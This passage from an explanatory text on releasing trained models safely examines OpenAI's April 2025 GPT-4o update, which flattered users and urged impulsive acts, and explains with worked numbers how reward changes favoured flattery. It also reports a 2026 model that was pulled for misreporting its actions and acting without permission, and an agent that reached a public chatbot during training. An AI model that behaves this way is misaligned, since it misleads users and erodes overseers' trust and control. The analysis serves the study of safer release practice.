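OpenAI released such a version in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

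The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes users' ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

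Changes that are individually harmless can combine badly. In an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

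Either of two changes alone would lower the weight from 0.8 to 0.7 and leave the honest answer ahead, but if both go into the same update, the weight falls to 0.6 and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change alone would not reveal this, so the test before release has to cover the combined version.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, its monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

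The rollback worked, but the faulty version had been in use for four to five days. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had acted on a harmful answer, that would have been 500,000 people, and restoring the old model would not have undone their decisions.

### A requirement that no test measured

The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no release test for it, so there was no number to compare with a limit. Its existing checks gave the following results:

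| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored questions | Generally good | Too narrow to detect sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No problem reported | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Lacked a detailed measure of sycophancy |
| Hands-on tests by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions |

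The user trial was also weak evidence because OpenAI's trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and this update had been trained partly to improve those ratings. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive ratings from 70% to 73%. With 100,000 ratings in each group, the difference is about 15 times its standard error. A larger trial would make the result look even more certain, but it would still not show whether the answers were good for the people who liked them.

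In its first post, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can rate a flattering answer immediately, long before the effects of receiving such answers for months appear.

The experts' impression was the only warning before the release. OpenAI had to decide whether a vague objection from a few people was enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

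Afterwards, OpenAI changed its rules in several ways:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is only an indirect measure or an expert's judgement.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of updates will include known limitations.

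Letting expert testers block an update makes sense where no good measure exists, but nobody knows how often they are wrong. OpenAI's account covers only one release, chosen because it failed. If testers also have a bad feeling about half of all good updates, following them every time would block many improvements. Still, a delay of a few weeks does little harm to a chat service that already has a decent version in use. Engineers can also use the testers' objections to decide what to measure next, and once they have that measure, they no longer have to rely on the objections alone.

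In a later case, in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its measured behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without the user's permission. This applies the comparison with the policy in use to behaviour instead of return.

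### Risk while the data is still being gathered

On the bidding platform, the intermediate versions inside `train(D)` were harmless because they never acted. A language model that trains by using tools acts during training, so its intermediate versions may cause harm before any pre-release review can prevent it. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a report that links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

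Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it has not yet reached this goal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and include live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

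By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate stages for research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also said that frontier training should run without live internet access. These are the company's descriptions of its own procedures, and they don't include error rates like the δ of a statistical release test.

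### Where the comparison with bidding breaks down

A bidding platform can measure its reward in dollars, but the reward for a language model's answer usually comes from a reward model or users' ratings, which only approximate what the developer wants. For mathematics and some programming tasks, a program can check the result instead, but the check may miss something that matters, such as a security flaw in code that passes every test.

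Language models also have no agreed cost signal. Overspending is measured in dollars, so an owner can set d at $1 a day. A language model can give bad medical advice, flatter someone into a poor decision, or delete a file, and there is no common scale for adding up these harms. A learned cost model, like the one Chittepu and colleagues used, produces a number, but people still have to decide what it should penalise and where to set the limit. Cursor said in its 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 that existing benchmarks don't capture qualities such as communication style well.

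The latest proposal for a shared standard doesn't supply such a scale either. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures a model's ability to predict text rather than its potential for harm. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers the figures hard to compare between laboratories.

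Much of the training data doesn't come from users. As Jackson and colleagues explain, developers train coding models mainly in simulated programming environments, where the computer is much easier to imitate than the person giving instructions. A model can therefore meet a requirement in simulation but violate it with real users, even if its parameters haven't changed. Training on live use removes this mismatch but exposes users to every version of the model.

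The theory for small problems is of little use here. SPIBB counts how often each action occurred in each situation, but most long conversations occur only once. Methods that multiply probability ratios have trouble with long answers. If the new model makes each token in a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely.

For single answers, developers can avoid those ratios by testing the candidate on stored requests, as Chittepu and colleagues did. Longer conversations are harder to test because the user's stored replies respond to the old model's answers. Developers cannot tell from these replies what the user would have written if the candidate had flattered them, or whether the user would still have trusted their own judgement after 50 such exchanges.
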